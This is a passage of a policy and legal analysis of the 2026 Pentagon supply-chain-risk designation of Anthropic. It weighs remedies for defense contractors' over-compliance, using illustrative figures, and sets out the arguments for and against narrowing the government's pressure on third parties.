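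By August, Holland & Knight's *Anthropic, Supply Chain Risk and the Future of AI in Federal Contracting* (2026) described compliance teams across the defense industry as "scrambling" but said AI adoption was not slowing down. This was an advertisement for a webinar, so the firm had reason to make the problem sound urgent. The webinar took place on August 27, the day Lin ruled.

Some advice, such as Blank Rome's, became more cautious after the September ruling. On October 2, CCIA called the ruling a troubling precedent that increased uncertainty for contractors. It was mainly concerned about companies that sell technology to the department, since any of them could now be deemed a supply chain risk for enforcing its own terms. The ruling therefore changed more for AI vendors than for the contractors that use their products. These accounts come from advisers and a trade group that sided with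 Anthropic, and contractors' actual purchases may not match them.

### What each remedy would change

A remedy can reduce over-compliance by lowering the chance of punishment or by making a firm willing to accept a higher chance of it. The table illustrates the second effect for the weapons maker, using invented but plausible amounts.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Drops Claude if the chance of punishment is above |
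|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.8% |
| Written scope notice | Halves the yearly cost of keeping uses apart, to $0.4 million | 0.9% |
| Safe harbor for good-faith narrow compliance | Removes $30 million of legal penalties from the possible loss | 0.86% |
| Government pays for every removal | Cuts the switching cost to zero | 0.3% |
| Right to cancel, plus a tested backup model | Cuts the switching cost to $0.5 million and lets the firm react in time to three of every four threats | 1.7% |

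**A written scope notice** would matter more than the table suggests, because it could also lower the chance of punishment. The government has already written much of the text for one. In March it told the D.C. Circuit that the Section 4713 determination only kept Anthropic's software from being used "in the performance of Department contracts". But it said this to judges, and contracting officers kept sending contractors different certificates.

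A useful notice would come from the department, bind its contracting officers and address the disputed uses, particularly code that engineers write with Claude under a general license. It should also cover the department's other powers because, according to Wiley, the government's lawyers said the department could still tell contractors not to write code with Claude, but not under the Section 3252 designation. Officials could also state in each solicitation that they will not consider a bidder's use of Claude outside the contract. A bidder that lost because of such use would then have grounds for a protest, if it could find out why it lost.

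**Withdrawing the Hegseth post** would nearly eliminate the risk that the ban returns, unless an official posted something similar again. Lin set the post aside, but the department never withdrew it. Suppose a contractor sees a 20 percent chance that a higher court revives the ban, and a 5 percent chance that the department would then punish the contractor. The combined risk of punishment is 1 percent, which is enough for the weapons maker to drop Claude.

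**A safe harbor** would protect a contractor that follows a reasonable narrow reading of the rule, even if a court later adopts a wider one. It would do little for the weapons maker, which mainly fears losing future contracts. The office software firm in the earlier example could lose $6 million. If $4 million of that were legal penalties, a safe harbor would reduce the possible loss to $2 million. Dropping Claude would cost the firm $3.2 million a year, so it would keep Claude even if it were certain to lose the $2 million.

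The department's written position would make it hard to prove that a contractor had acted recklessly, but the department could not create a complete safe harbor by itself, because whistleblowers can sue under the False Claims Act without its approval. The rule should also protect a prime contractor that relies on a supplier's narrow statement, because primes would then have less reason to ask about the supplier's whole company.

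**A clause against wider flow-down** could help subcontractors most, since they often lose the choice of whether to keep a vendor when a prime sends them a questionnaire. A ban on broad questions would be hard to enforce because a prime can drop a small supplier without giving a reason. The department could instead write a standard certificate covering only contract performance and treat any prime that uses it as compliant, which would make the narrow form the easiest one to send.

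**Notice and a hearing** would help the vendor more directly than its customers. Section 4713 already requires notice before an exclusion, except in urgent cases, and Hegseth used that exception. Hearing from the vendor first might have led the department to define the exclusion more precisely before contractors had to react.

Public notice could also make over-compliance worse. Russian imports fell while they were still legal because traders expected sanctions, and contractors could use a 30-day notice period to drop the vendor. Officials could reduce this effect by notifying the vendor privately. They could also consult a few contractors in confidence about how they use the product, since neither statute gives the vendor's customers a right to be heard.

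**Reimbursement** can backfire by making it cheaper to leave. If the government paid for every removal of Claude, the weapons maker would drop it once the chance of punishment reached 0.3 percent, instead of 0.8 percent. The government should pay only for removals that a contracting officer has ordered in writing. That would give contractors a reason to wait for the order and the department a reason not to write it too broadly.

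**Vendor terms** are the only remedy on the list that needs no government action. A right to cancel limits how much a customer wastes if it has to leave, which is why some of Anthropic's partners demanded one in March. But a customer can use that right only if it has something to switch to. A&O Shearman advised all organizations, including those without government contracts, to check how much they depended on one AI vendor. A firm with a working backup can keep Claude until a real threat appears. This plan fails if a ban takes effect immediately, as Hegseth declared his did.

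Congress could make several of these protections last longer than one administration. It could state in Section 4713 that the section does not restrict a contractor's other commercial business. The DeepSeek ban is a partial model, since it covers AI used in "the performance of a contract". Law firms still summarized that ban too broadly, so also listing what contractors may continue to do would make the law clearer. Congress could also limit the urgency exception's use against American companies that have openly disclosed the restriction at issue. Officials would still decide which contractors get new work, and under any law it would be hard to prove why they chose one bid over another.

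### Should the gap be narrowed?

People who want to narrow the gap see over-compliance as a punishment that no law allows. Lin called the ban in the Hegseth post a "secondary boycott", meaning it pressed third parties to stop dealing with the target. She and the trade associations cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the NRA accused a New York financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish views the officials dislike. On this argument, a contractor that drops Anthropic out of fear is not choosing freely, and the government is responsible for at least part of the harm.

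Anthropic also argues that the principles at stake affect every contractor whose views the government dislikes (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In October, it told the D.C. Circuit that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Vendors that expect their other customers to leave after a dispute with the Pentagon may accept terms they consider unsafe, even when the Pentagon has no legal power to take those customers away.

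The opposing argument starts from freedom of contract. Nobody is entitled to a contractor's business, and a firm may prefer one AI vendor for reasons of cost, security or politics. The department may also choose its suppliers, as Lin accepted. The department's defenders add that wartime mistakes can kill people and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess its decisions. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, saying that judges should be reluctant to manage "how, and through whom" the department gets vital AI during a conflict, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The September majority added that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed.

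The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the department. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed one of the fifteen, and a fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed the one for the department. The count reflects who chose to file more than who is right, but the retired officers' brief shows that people with military experience disagreed about whether the exclusion made the country safer.

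The wartime argument is a good reason to keep Claude out of defense work, but it does little to justify the loss of civilian business. A human resources office's use of Claude does not affect how the department gets AI for a war. The department's best reply is that contractors share code and staff between divisions, so a company-wide ban is safer than a boundary that nobody can check. That reply has some force for software firms that maintain one code base, but much less for a bank or an airline. The department also never made the finding that would support that reply.

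Defenders of the wide threat could also openly argue that it gives the government bargaining power. On February 24, three days before the post, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated its product as essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile as assessments of the same risk, but both make sense as pressure to accept the department's terms. A government can reasonably use its own purchases as pressure, but using other companies' purchases is different because those companies bear much of the cost and Congress never gave the department that power.

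Freedom of contract is a good reason not to force anyone to keep Claude, but it doesn't justify leaving the threat in place, since a firm that drops Claude out of fear is not choosing very freely. Most of the remedies would address the threat without forcing anyone to keep Claude. Even after a clear scope notice and the withdrawal of the post, a contractor could drop Claude because it prefers another model or agrees with Hegseth, and the department could keep Claude out of its weapons.
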